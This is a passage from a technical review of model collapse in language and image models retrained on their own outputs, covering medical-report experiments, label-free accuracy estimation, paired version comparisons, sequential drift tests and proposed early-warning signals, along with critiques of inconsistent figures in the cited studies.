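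The numbering differs here. "Generation 1" is the model trained on real summaries, so generation 4 had been through only three rounds of training on synthetic text. Agreement between the physicians, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), was 0.705 for the amount changed and 0.747 for the amount kept. That is good agreement for free editing, though there were only two physicians.

Over half of the text needed changing before any synthetic training, so the tool was already poor, and the loop made it worse. Edit distance counts a reworded sentence the same as a corrected dose, so it doesn't measure how many of the changes prevented harm.

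The physicians in the study by He and colleagues rewrote nearly everything the later models produced. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues argue the study shows, which is that human review fails because busy doctors miss errors in fluent text. But the physicians had been told to look for faults, and nobody tested them under time pressure, so the study does not establish how people respond to confident answers.

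### Two things the paper calls confidence

One sign of the model's confidence is low perplexity on its own text. After four rounds of training on generated reports alone, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output and 211.5 on real reports, a ratio of 196 that He and colleagues call a confidence gap. A perplexity of 1.08 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.93, but this high probability mostly reflects how repetitive the generated reports had become.

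The other is reassuring wording. "No acute findings" is a claim about a patient and includes no probability. A model might write it with a token probability of 0.99 or 0.55, and the reader would see the same words, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the model is overconfident.

The researchers didn't compare the models' probability for each finding with whether the finding was present, so the experiment can't establish whether the models became surer of wrong diagnoses, whether calibration got worse, or whether confidence still separated good reports from bad ones. An operator who monitored only fluency and perplexity on the model's own output would have missed the severe damage, but perplexity on real notes rose sharply. Measuring it requires human-written text but no diagnosis labels.

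### Three remedies

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, starting from 5,000 radiology reports. They mixed real reports into each round, increased the number of generated reports, or filtered the mix. The filter kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words |
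|---|---|---|
| 5,000 generated reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Generated reports rising from 10,000 to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.81 | not given |
| 75% real | 6.21 | not given |

*Results after four rounds. The starting perplexity was about 5.4.*

Mixing in a quarter real data prevented almost all of the rise in perplexity, but vocabulary ended lower than with no real data. Filtering more than doubled the number of distinct words, to 93, which is still less than 3% of the starting vocabulary. The abstract's statement that mixing and filtering "effectively preserves diversity" is therefore hard to accept for text. A model could apparently predict real reports fairly well and still generate very few of the words in them.

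Adding more generated text made perplexity worse. That fits the theory, since larger samples reduce random drift but don't undo sharpened sampling. The model also trained up to five times as much per round on the larger sets, because the number of passes stayed at ten. The difference between 211.5 and 346.6 may not be meaningful, as the first figure has a standard deviation of 209.

Real data helped the image generator more clearly. With generated images alone, the share of X-rays that appeared to show men rose from 53.2% to 69.5% in four rounds, but with 50% real images it ended at 52.6%. Image quality with a filtered mix containing 25% real images was close to that with an unfiltered mix containing 50%.

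### Figures that disagree

Several of the paper's numbers conflict, apart from the pneumothorax results:

| Result | Conflict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary loss in radiology reports | Given as 98.9%, but a fall from 12,078 to about 200 words is 98.3% | 98.9% is correct for the X-ray model, which went from 8,186 words to 94 |
| X-rays called normal at the start | 40.1% or 60% | 60% is probably the abnormal share |
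| Fall in the clinical safety score | 70% or 55% | 55%, which matches the scores of 0.843 and 0.381 |
| Starting vocabulary in the tests of remedies | 6,025 or 3,611 words | Unclear |
| Confidence gap with no real data | 196-fold or 140-fold | Two different values for perplexity on the model's own text |

The safety score averages sensitivity, freedom from invented findings, and usefulness. With sensitivity at 8% and invented findings in about 20% of reports, the score would be at least 0.29 even if usefulness were zero. A fall to 0.29 would be a 65% drop, so a 70% drop is impossible.

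These errors don't reverse any of the main trends, but they make the exact percentages unsafe to quote without checking. The abstract lists pneumothorax and effusions as findings that vanish, but effusion survived in the text-only reports, and the paper gives contradictory results for both conditions in the X-ray experiment.

### From the simulation to a hospital

He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated the process and that real contamination may be more gradual. They cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI in clinical work, but that figure doesn't measure how much AI-written text ends up in training data. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article on the same kind of loop, describes it as a theoretical risk.

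Hospital software also tends to rewrite what a clinician has recorded about a real patient, whereas several of the simulated models wrote notes about invented patients. *The Slop Paradox* (Ansari, 2026) measured the effect of rewriting real reports once, with no retraining. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways: as summaries for the patient's record, in a standard format, and as teaching cases. The summaries lost 51.4% of the medical terms and other clinical entities in the originals.

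Rare conditions fared no worse than common ones in that test, contrary to Ansari's prediction. The selective loss of rare findings in the simulated loop therefore probably comes from models training on generated text and sampling from what they learned, rather than from AI rewriting alone.

The rewrites removed expressions of doubt, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", more often. In the 94 reports that contained any, they removed 26% to 44% of these expressions on average, depending on the task. Rewriting can therefore make a medical record sound more certain before any model has trained on it.

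## What monitoring without labels can and cannot show

Perplexity on real notes revealed the damage in the medical-records loop, but many operators have no such reference text, only a log of users' questions, the model's answers and its confidence in them. They cannot determine the model's accuracy from such a log, however long it is.

### Two worlds with the same log

A model's accuracy cannot be calculated from a log of its answers and confidence alone. Suppose a log of 1,000 questions has an average confidence of 85%, and in one entry the model answers with 90% confidence that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. The log would be the same if the drug were harmful. If 80 answers are right under one set of facts and wrong under another, and the other 920 do not change, accuracy could be 84% in the first case and 76% in the second. Any formula that uses only the log gives the same estimate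 in both cases, so it must be off by at least four points in one of them.

Adding entropy or agreement to the log doesn't help, because these also come from the model's outputs and could be identical in both worlds. To rule out one of the worlds, the operator needs either labels or an assumption about how the model's errors relate to its confidence.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give the formal version. Their operator has labeled data from before some change and only unlabeled questions from after it. For a model $f$, accuracy after the change is

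$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,p(y=f(x)\mid x)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is the right answer and $p(y\mid x)$ describes which answers are right for which questions. The operator can observe $x$ and $f(x)$. Without further assumptions, the data determine the accuracy only if they also determine $p(y\mid x)$. But anyone who knew $p(y\mid x)$ could give the best possible answer to every question. In general, then, estimating accuracy without labels is as hard as answering the questions perfectly, and no estimator works in every situation.

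Monitoring a model retrained on its own outputs is easier in one respect than the case Garg and colleagues had in mind, where the model is fixed and the data change. Retraining changes the model but not the correct answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. An operator who has paid for 1,000 labels can put the same questions to every later version and reuse the labels. This works only while the test questions and their answers stay out of the training data and the questions still resemble what users ask.

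### Estimators that read accuracy off confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy from confidence by assuming that the relationship between the two persists. Here is how three of them would handle an invented model that becomes surer while it gets worse:

| Method | Estimate of accuracy | At the start | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence | 85% | 88% |
| Difference of confidence | Starting accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence | 84% | 87% |
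| Average thresholded confidence | Share of answers above a confidence threshold | 84% | 89% |
| True accuracy | | 84% | 76% |

Average confidence estimates accuracy correctly only if the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. Difference of confidence can still be correct when the model is overconfident, provided the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

Average thresholded confidence, a method proposed by Garg and colleagues, uses labeled data to choose a confidence threshold. If the model starts at 84% accuracy, the operator picks the threshold that 84% of its answers exceed. The share of later answers above that threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy. This estimate is correct whenever the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, which can happen even if the model is badly calibrated.

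Sharpening upsets that balance. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the operator retrains on answers sampled at temperature 0.8, with the idealised perfect fit used earlier. After five rounds, every two-option answer that started with confidence above about 57% has passed the threshold, so the estimate has risen even though accuracy hasn't changed. In Sumit and colleagues' quiz-answer loop, average confidence would also have overestimated accuracy, by about five points even with the initial temperature correction.

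Refitting the threshold on labeled questions after each round removes much of this error, but the labels already give the new version's accuracy on those questions. The estimator is then useful only for predicting accuracy on other questions, assuming that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way there.

### When agreement certifies an answer

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement among repeated answers tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but agreement isn't itself a probability of being right. It can still guarantee that an answer is right if the operator knows enough about how the model makes mistakes.

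Khanbayov and Kurban derived the condition. Let $P(a^*)$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability of its most common wrong answer. Its errors are spread at level $L$ if

$$\beta\le\frac{1-P(a^*)}{L}$$

If the model's most common answer is wrong, its share is $\beta$, which cannot exceed $1/L$, so an answer with a share above $1/L$ must be right. When errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, a share above one third is enough, and with two wrong answers it takes more than half. When the model favors a single wrong answer, $L$ is 1 and no share can exceed the threshold of 100%, so even unanimous agreement does not show that the answer is right.

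Measuring $L$ requires knowing the right answers, so an operator has to measure it on labeled questions and assume that the result applies elsewhere. On their chart questions, Khanbayov and Kurban report median values of 1.33 to 1.50 for three models, which put the threshold between 67% and 75%. Using the median is not safe, because the errors were more concentrated than the median on about half of the questions with a wrong majority, and some of those majorities could pass the threshold. These reported values also contradict a sentence in the paper's limitations section, probably left over from an earlier draft, that $L$ has not yet been measured.

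Retraining can make a measured $L$ out of date. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, another 30% and the right answer 30%. $L$ is then 1.75 and the threshold is 57%, so the leading wrong answer doesn't pass. After six rounds of the same idealised sharpening at temperature 0.8, that answer's share rises to 60%, and an operator still using the original threshold would accept the answer as certainly right.

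The number of samples matters too, since the guarantee applies to the model's true shares. If a model splits evenly between two answers, each has a true share of 50%, but the more common answer in a sample of eight has an average share of 64%, because chance affects which answer comes out ahead. In 29% of such samples, at least six of the eight answers match. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring the share of answer pairs that match instead. On average, this equals the chance that two independent answers agree, which is never higher than the true share of the most common answer.

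### What comparing two versions gives

Putting the same questions to an old and a new version of a model produces a limit on the change in accuracy without any labels. Where the two answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong. If their answers differ on a share $d$ of the questions, then

$$\left|\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}\right|\le d$$

Comparing the old and new versions' answers to the same questions limits how much accuracy can have changed, with no assumption about calibration. If the answers differ on 60 of 1,000 questions, accuracy on that set has changed by at most six points. The comparison doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, because a model that has corrected 60 mistakes and a model that has made 60 new ones would both differ from the old version on 60 answers.

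Only the 60 questions that the two versions answer differently need labels. Suppose experts find that the old version was right on 35 of them, the new version on 10, and neither on the other 15. Accuracy has then fallen by 25 questions in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. The 60 labels give the exact change in accuracy across all 1,000 questions, but not the accuracy of either version.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a test for deciding whether such a fall could be chance. They call a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. If $f$ is the share of questions that flip and $q$ is the fraction of flips from right to wrong, then

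$$\text{fall in accuracy}=f\,(2q-1)$$

In the example, $f$ is 4.5% and $q$ is 35/45, which again gives 2.5 points. If the two versions were equally accurate in general, flips would be as likely in one direction as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 35 or more heads in 45 tosses is about 1 in 8,000. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon designed the test for models compressed to cut running costs, and found that it could detect measured falls as small as 0.3%. The test uses only right-or-wrong scores, so it works equally well for retrained models.

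The comparison depends on which answers the program counts as the same. Counting "5 mg" and "50 mg" as the same makes the limit wrong, while counting every rewording as a different answer leaves the limit valid but gives the experts more to check.

Random sampling also inflates the differences. At temperature 1, a model that splits 60/40 between two answers disagrees with itself 48% of the time. Comparing answers at temperature 0 avoids most of this, but Kübler and colleagues note that tiny rounding differences between machines or batches can still change an unmodified model's answers. An operator can run the original version twice to see how much disagreement to expect without any retraining.

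### What it costs to detect a small fall

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula for the number of questions:

$$N=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

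The number 1.960 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The fall, $\delta$, is 0.02. The variance $\sigma^2$ depends on the design.

If each version answers a separate sample of questions, the variances add: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1956. The operator then needs about 3,840 labeled questions per version. If both versions answer the same questions, the variance is approximately the flip rate. With flips on 5% of the questions, the variance is about 0.05, and about 980 labeled questions are enough.

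| Fall from 90% | Separate samples, per version | Same questions for both | Expected flips among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 680 | 250 | 20 |
| 2 points | 3,840 | 980 | 49 |
| 1 point | 14,750 | 3,140 | 126 |

*The third column assumes that retraining corrects 1.5% of the answers in every case and breaks enough others to produce the fall.*

Experts may need to check far fewer than 980 questions, since only those on which the two answers differ need checking. These include all 49 expected flips, plus any questions on which one wrong answer replaced another.

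Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same questions reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction in the 90%-to-88% example is almost fourfold because two versions of one model should agree more often than unrelated models do. Kotawala also warns that users of standard sample-size calculators can easily make the mistake of applying the usual adjustment for shared questions to the output. With three of the five tools and formulas tested, this gives half the correct number, such as 515 instead of 1,028.

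These sample sizes assume that questions flip independently. Retraining may damage a whole subject at once, in which case 1,000 questions from a few subjects carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. When Kotawala allowed for such grouping on another benchmark, the test could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighboring ranks, up from four.

### Why to keep the original model

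Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a steady decline. Suppose each round of retraining makes 1% of the answers go from right to wrong and 0.5% go from wrong to right, affecting different questions each time. An operator who investigates only when more than 3% of answers change between versions may never investigate, even though accuracy falls by five percentage points over ten rounds.

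The small changes also take more questions to detect. By the same formula, detecting a half-point fall with flips on 1.5% of questions takes about 4,700 questions. Detecting a five-point fall between the original model and round 10, with flips on 15% of questions, takes about 470.

The reference model therefore needs to stay frozen. If the operator can't keep running it, the next best option is a stored set of its answers, with the exact prompts and settings used. But some of the reference model's answers were wrong from the start, and others will become wrong as the world changes, so when a retrained model disagrees with it, the new answer may be better.

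### A small subject can fail unnoticed

If 1% of questions concern a rare disease and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, total accuracy falls by only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points. A random sample of 980 questions would contain about ten on that disease, and a test designed to detect a two-point fall would usually miss one this small.

Testing the subject separately takes far fewer questions. The formula gives about 17 per version to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, although it is only approximate for such small samples. But the operator has to know which subject to test. An operator who tests 100 subjects at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the 100 tests fixes this but raises the number of questions to about 40 per subject, or 4,000 in all. Model collapse removes rare content first, so rare subjects are the most likely to need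 testing.

### Checking after every round

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh questions after each of 20 harmless updates has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests keep that chance below a chosen limit no matter how often or how long the operator checks.

The test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment. It then updates a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when this exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a stated probability. The test ignores harmless changes in the data, but it needs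 labels as it runs.

Another kind of sequential test is a series of fair bets. It starts with one unit of play money and bets on each flip between the original and the current version. A flip from right to wrong multiplies the money by 1.4, and a flip from wrong to right multiplies it by 0.6. When the versions are equally accurate, the average multiplier is 1, so the money has no tendency to grow. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the general rule for such tests that stopping when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at or below $\alpha$. For a 5% limit, the target is 20 units. With 34 harmful flips and 15 helpful ones, the total is about 44, enough for an alarm. With 27 and 22, it is about 0.12.

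The size of that bet suits a model in which 70% of the flips are harmful, a share the operator wouldn't know beforehand. General-purpose sequential tests are more conservative. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, allowing for continuous checking roughly doubled the threshold for the test statistic. The guarantee also requires fresh questions, so an operator who reuses one labeled set every round can still measure accuracy on that set but can't count each round as new evidence.

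Averaging over the whole period delays detection further. Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 900 questions wrong and 20% of later ones. With a tolerance of five points, the running average doesn't pass 15% until after another 900 questions, even if the operator knows every error. An operator can react sooner by starting a new test at each step, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, so that old successes don't outweigh recent failures.

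### Sequential alarms without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts where the main model will make large errors. The method uses labeled data to set the threshold for flagging an input, then raises an alarm when the share of flagged inputs rises too far. Its limit on false alarms holds if wrongly flagged inputs are no more common after deployment than before it. The researchers acknowledge that this condition won't always hold exactly, though they found only small violations in realistic tests.

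The method suits a fixed model that receives new kinds of input, but not a model retrained on its own outputs, because the error predictor uses only the input. If users keep asking the same kinds of question, the predictor flags the same share of them, however much the retrained model's answers have changed. The operator would have to use labels to fit a new error predictor for each version of the model.

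The closest match to own-output retraining is in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025), which monitors image classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabeled pictures and compares their errors with those of the original model. The alarm flags predictions with low confidence. Some of the update methods make a model more confident as they run, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. The researchers therefore reset the threshold at every step, using the current model's results on 1,000 labeled examples from before deployment. The method needs no labels for new data beyond those examples.

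The method's guarantee also covers only false alarms. The alarm is based on a lower limit for the error rate, roughly the share of flagged predictions minus the share that the original model would have had flagged by mistake. A confident wrong answer isn't flagged, so it lowers this limit. Confident errors are the failure that matters in silent degradation, but a model could make many of them without triggering the alarm or violating the method's assumption.

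When Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a classifier collapse until it gave every picture the same class, the alarm went off. The labeled examples probably helped, since a collapsed model also fails on those, which changes the threshold. But for methods that update only a classifier's last layer, confidence failed to trigger an alarm even when the data changed severely, and the researchers had to use a different signal. They also point out that checking the method's assumption requires labels for the new data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also proves that its method detects deterioration only under assumptions about how the data change.

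### A few labels and many estimates

Combining a few true labels with many estimated ones avoids these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to estimate labels and the true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On a separate random sample of 200 answers, the judge marks 11% as wrong, but experts mark 16%. The judge's rate is five points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 17%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise.

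In their language-model test, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabeled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 using the true labels alone, so it needed only about 30 fewer labels. With stronger judges, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate image test, the monitored model's own confidence replaced the judge, and the alarm also came about 30 steps earlier. Confidence can therefore reduce the number of true labels needed, as long as some remain to correct it.

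*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a provider may also update a judge model without notice, so a falling score may reflect a stricter judge instead of a worse product. A more lenient judge could hide a real decline. Fresh expert labels at each check correct for both problems, but a correction calculated once and reused misses later changes in the judge.

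## Tests of proposed warning signals

A useful warning signal changes before accuracy falls and does not change when nothing is wrong. Researchers tend to report how early a signal changes but not its false alarms, even though a signal that triggered an alarm in every round would also come before any fall in accuracy.

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, accepted a detector only if it gave false alarms in 3% to 7% of normal cases. No detector qualified on data from financial markets and a film recommender. Mullett's own detector never went off, and another went off in 4 of 16 market crises but also in 14 of 38 normal periods. The rule can also exclude promising signals. One detector caught 11% of the recommender failures but failed the test because its false-alarm rate, 1.4%, was too low. Mullett left the same test on language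 models for later work.

None of the retraining studies below reports a false-alarm rate, though several contain results that show what can set an alarm off wrongly.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Reported lead | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on fixed prompts | The prompts | Median of two rounds | Goes off in a run that never collapsed |
| Variety of the generated text | The text | None consistent | Training on human text can cause the same change |
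| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Labels | One round, but the figures conflict | 91% precision, with no counts |
| Conformal coverage | Labels | Several updates | None |
| Score for incoming text | Clean human text | Comes before training | About 4% to 7% of clean documents in small tests |

### Entropy on a fixed set of prompts

*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2026) measures a model's average entropy on the same 2,000 prompts after every round. The alarm goes off when entropy drops below half its starting value, so it responds to rising confidence rather than rising uncertainty.

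In the main experiment, Zhang retrained a model of about 30 million parameters on its own imitations of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Averaged over five runs, entropy fell from 4.52 to 2.19 by round 4, just under half its starting value. Perplexity on real stories fell from 68.0 to 37.9 by round 3, stayed near that low in round 4, and then climbed to about 10 million by round 14. The alarm came a median of two rounds before collapse, which Zhang defines as perplexity above five times its lowest value.

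The early rounds are hard to interpret because the model was still learning from real stories, which made up 75%, 50% and then 25% of the training data, and learning justifiably makes a model more confident. Comparing entropy with the natural logarithm of perplexity on human text can help separate learning from overconfidence, because the two are about equal when a model's token probabilities are accurate. At the start, entropy was 4.52 and log perplexity was 4.22, so the model was slightly underconfident. By round 4 they were 2.19 and roughly 3.6, so it was very overconfident. This comparison assumes that the prompts resemble the test stories and that Zhang used natural logarithms, but it supports the claim that something had gone wrong while perplexity still looked good.

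The alarm does less well on Zhang's other language experiment, in which GPT-2 trained on its own imitations of Wikipedia text. It goes off in round 4, when entropy first falls below 1.74, half its starting value. By then perplexity is 50.1, more than double its low of 23.0. Zhang defines collapse as perplexity above five times its low, which happens in round 7, so the alarm comes three rounds before collapse. But an operator who acted when perplexity doubled would have had a warning at least as early.

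In a second GPT-2 run, real text made up 10% of the training data and the model never collapsed. Entropy still fell below half its starting value in round 2, triggering the warning two rounds earlier than in the run that collapsed.

Representation drift, another of Zhang's signals, has the same weakness. It is how much a model's internal activations on the fixed prompts change from one round to the next, and Zhang treats shrinking drift as a warning. In five TinyStories runs, generated text made up at most half of the training data after round 3. None of these models collapsed, but their drift began to shrink at round 2.6 on average, nearly the same time as in the runs that did collapse. Zhang concludes that internal narrowing and visible collapse are separate events. For an operator who wants a warning of visible collapse, these warnings are false alarms.

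Zhang also used entropy to control the retraining, reducing the share of generated text as entropy fell. Perplexity stayed low, but a constant 27% share, chosen afterwards to match the average share under entropy control, gave slightly better final perplexity. Zhang describes the method as needing no original data, but in this experiment a smaller share of generated text appears to mean a larger share of real stories. Those stories were probably the main reason perplexity stayed low.

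An early warning would still be useful. When Zhang tried to repair damaged models from one run by training them further, those from later in the run needed much more real data.

The halving rule would have triggered an alarm in round 4 of the quiz-answer loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, because entropy on the model's own answers had fallen by 60%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in that loop, but errors among the most confident fifth of answers rose by half. The alarm would therefore have been correct as a sign of overconfidence but wrong as a forecast of lower accuracy over the next round.

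*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues from theory that entropy-based warnings cannot work for one class of feedback systems. In these systems, diversity disappears suddenly, without the slower recovery from disturbances that comes before a gradual tipping point. Zhang's alarm instead depends on the level of entropy, which fell over several rounds in the TinyStories runs. The argument is therefore stronger against alarms based on slower recovery than against Zhang's.

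### Counting words and rare content

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends that developers track distinct word sequences, entropy and the coverage of rare content in every round, and go back to an earlier version when these deteriorate. Measuring all three takes little computation, but deciding which changes count as deterioration is difficult.

Srivastava retrained GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds, sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation, and then compared texts of equal length:

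| Measure | Change over nine rounds | Apparent trend in variety |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in the whole text | Down 43% | Falling |
| Distinct words as a share of each 100-word stretch | From 0.746 to 0.841 | Rising |
| Chance that two randomly chosen words match | Down by nearly half | Rising |

The measures disagree because the model lost rare words and also used the most common ones less. A count of distinct words falls when rare words disappear, while the chance of a match depends mostly on the common words.

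The sampling temperature also changes the result. All of Srivastava's measures showed variety falling at a low temperature and rising at a high one, but each switched at a different temperature. The measure most sensitive to common words switched at about 0.93, and the count of distinct words at about 1.04. Between these temperatures, an operator could see one measure show variety rising and another show it falling in the same round.

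Fine-tuning on human text could produce the same split between the measures while the model got better at predicting human text. An alarm based on the split would then be false. Srivastava found no measure whose direction of change reliably identified the models that had become worse at predicting human text.

Counting rare content can mislead in another way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on a mix of real and generated pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, so the category looked safe. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise added to the pictures had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and these replaced the lost bags in the count.

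The same researchers tried forecasting instead of monitoring. They ran many single rounds of training from different starting mixes, then linked the results mathematically to estimate the risk of losing a rare category's core after six rounds. For nine of ten simple generators, the estimates were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behavior changed from round to round, the error was 16.4 points. The method can warn well in advance, but it needs real data and many extra training runs, and the researchers did not test it on language models.

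### Does calibration get worse before accuracy?

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published claim for an early warning in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They trained open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for one to three rounds, on data that was 0% to 50% generated text. After each round, they computed ECE on labeled test questions. Their alarm goes off when ECE is more than 50% above its starting value.

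They report that this alarm predicted a significant fall in accuracy in the next round with 91% precision and 87% recall. In other words, a fall followed 91% of the alarms, and an alarm preceded 87% of the falls. Their main example is the 6.9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with 30% generated text:

| Round | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
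| 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

In round 1, expected calibration error (ECE) rises by 75%, while accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, or about four of the 1,319 test questions. This warning therefore comes one round before accuracy clearly falls.

But elsewhere in the paper, Du and colleagues give an accuracy of 19.3% for what appears to be the same condition, with the same model, task, share of generated text and round. That is a fall of 4.8 points, or about 63 questions, which they mark as statistically significant. The 19.3% figure appears in three of their tables, and the 23.8% figure appears in one table and in the discussion of early warning. The claim of an early warning depends on the 23.8% figure, because if 19.3% is correct, accuracy fell in the same round as ECE rose.

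The lower figure would also explain most of the rise in ECE. In an overconfident model, a 4.8-point fall in accuracy at unchanged confidence raises ECE by roughly 0.05, and the reported rise was 0.06. The proposed warning signal could then be mostly another measure of the same loss of accuracy.

Du and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the length of the lead, putting it at two to three rounds in one place and one to two in another. In the example, it is one round. No experiment lasted more than three rounds.

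The alarm's precision (91%) and recall (87%) are reported without counts, so they don't determine its false-alarm rate. Only about 60 training runs went past the first round, so there were at most about 60 predictions. If accuracy fell in 46 of 60 cases, the alarm could have caught 40 of those and gone off wrongly in 4 of the 14 stable cases, a false-alarm rate of 29%. If accuracy fell in only 23 cases, the alarm could have caught 20 and gone off wrongly in 2 of the 37 stable ones, a rate of 5%. Both possibilities match the reported precision and recall.

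Two signals that don't require labels did worse in the same experiments. The variety of the output fell at the same time as accuracy, so it gave no early warning. Perplexity was inconsistent and sometimes improved while accuracy fell, which Du and colleagues attribute to the model's growing confidence in wrong answers.

Sumit and colleagues started with the same hypothesis, that calibration gets worse before accuracy does. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs and required a change of at least 0.02. Calibration changed first in one of the three runs. The result was undetermined in the other two because raw calibration changed by less than the minimum. Accuracy didn't fall in any run, so even the supporting run doesn't show that a change in calibration predicts a loss of accuracy.

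The figures from that loop also allow a rough test of the 50% rule. After an initial temperature correction, the starting model had an ECE of 0.074 and an accuracy of 0.573. With the same correction still in place five rounds later, the results were:

| Training method | ECE | Rise in ECE | Alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.090 | 22% | No | 0.567 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.112 | 51% | Yes | 0.563 |
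| Focal loss | 0.147 | 99% | Yes | 0.565 |
| Half reference answers | 0.192 | 159% | Yes | 0.569 |

The rule misses the standard loop, which made the model overconfident. It raises an alarm for three methods that made the model underconfident and lowered accuracy by at most a point. Accuracy might have fallen in later rounds, but nothing in these five rounds suggests it. If the operator used raw ECE, without the temperature correction, the rule wouldn't raise an alarm for any of the four.

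Much of this trouble arises because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Mean confidence minus accuracy does, although Du and colleagues found it slightly less reliable than ECE as a warning. Both measures require labels, which can also be used to measure accuracy directly. A calibration alarm is therefore worth adding only if it predicts what will happen in the next round of retraining, and the figures used so far as evidence that it can are inconsistent.

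### Conformal coverage

Conformal methods give the user a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer. To build the sets, an operator takes questions with known answers and records the probability the model gives each correct answer. The operator then sets a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. With 200 questions, the cut-off is the 181st-highest probability. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

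If the new questions resemble the labeled ones, these sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee applies only to the model that supplied the probabilities, so the old cut-off may no longer be suitable after retraining.

Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%, and the model gives a wrong answer 75% and the right one 25%, so both are in the set. If retraining sharpens these probabilities to 92% and 8%, the right answer drops out of the set. Accuracy doesn't change, because the top answer was already wrong.

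Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured this in five models from three families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one task after another and kept the original cut-offs. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across all the classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4 points. Shihab and colleagues report that coverage got worse several updates before accuracy fell by a comparable amount, but they don't say how often coverage fell without a later loss of accuracy.

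The models in these experiments were trained on new tasks with supplied labels, not on their own outputs. Sharpening should also lower coverage when models are retrained on their own outputs, for the reason in the example above, but these experiments don't test that.

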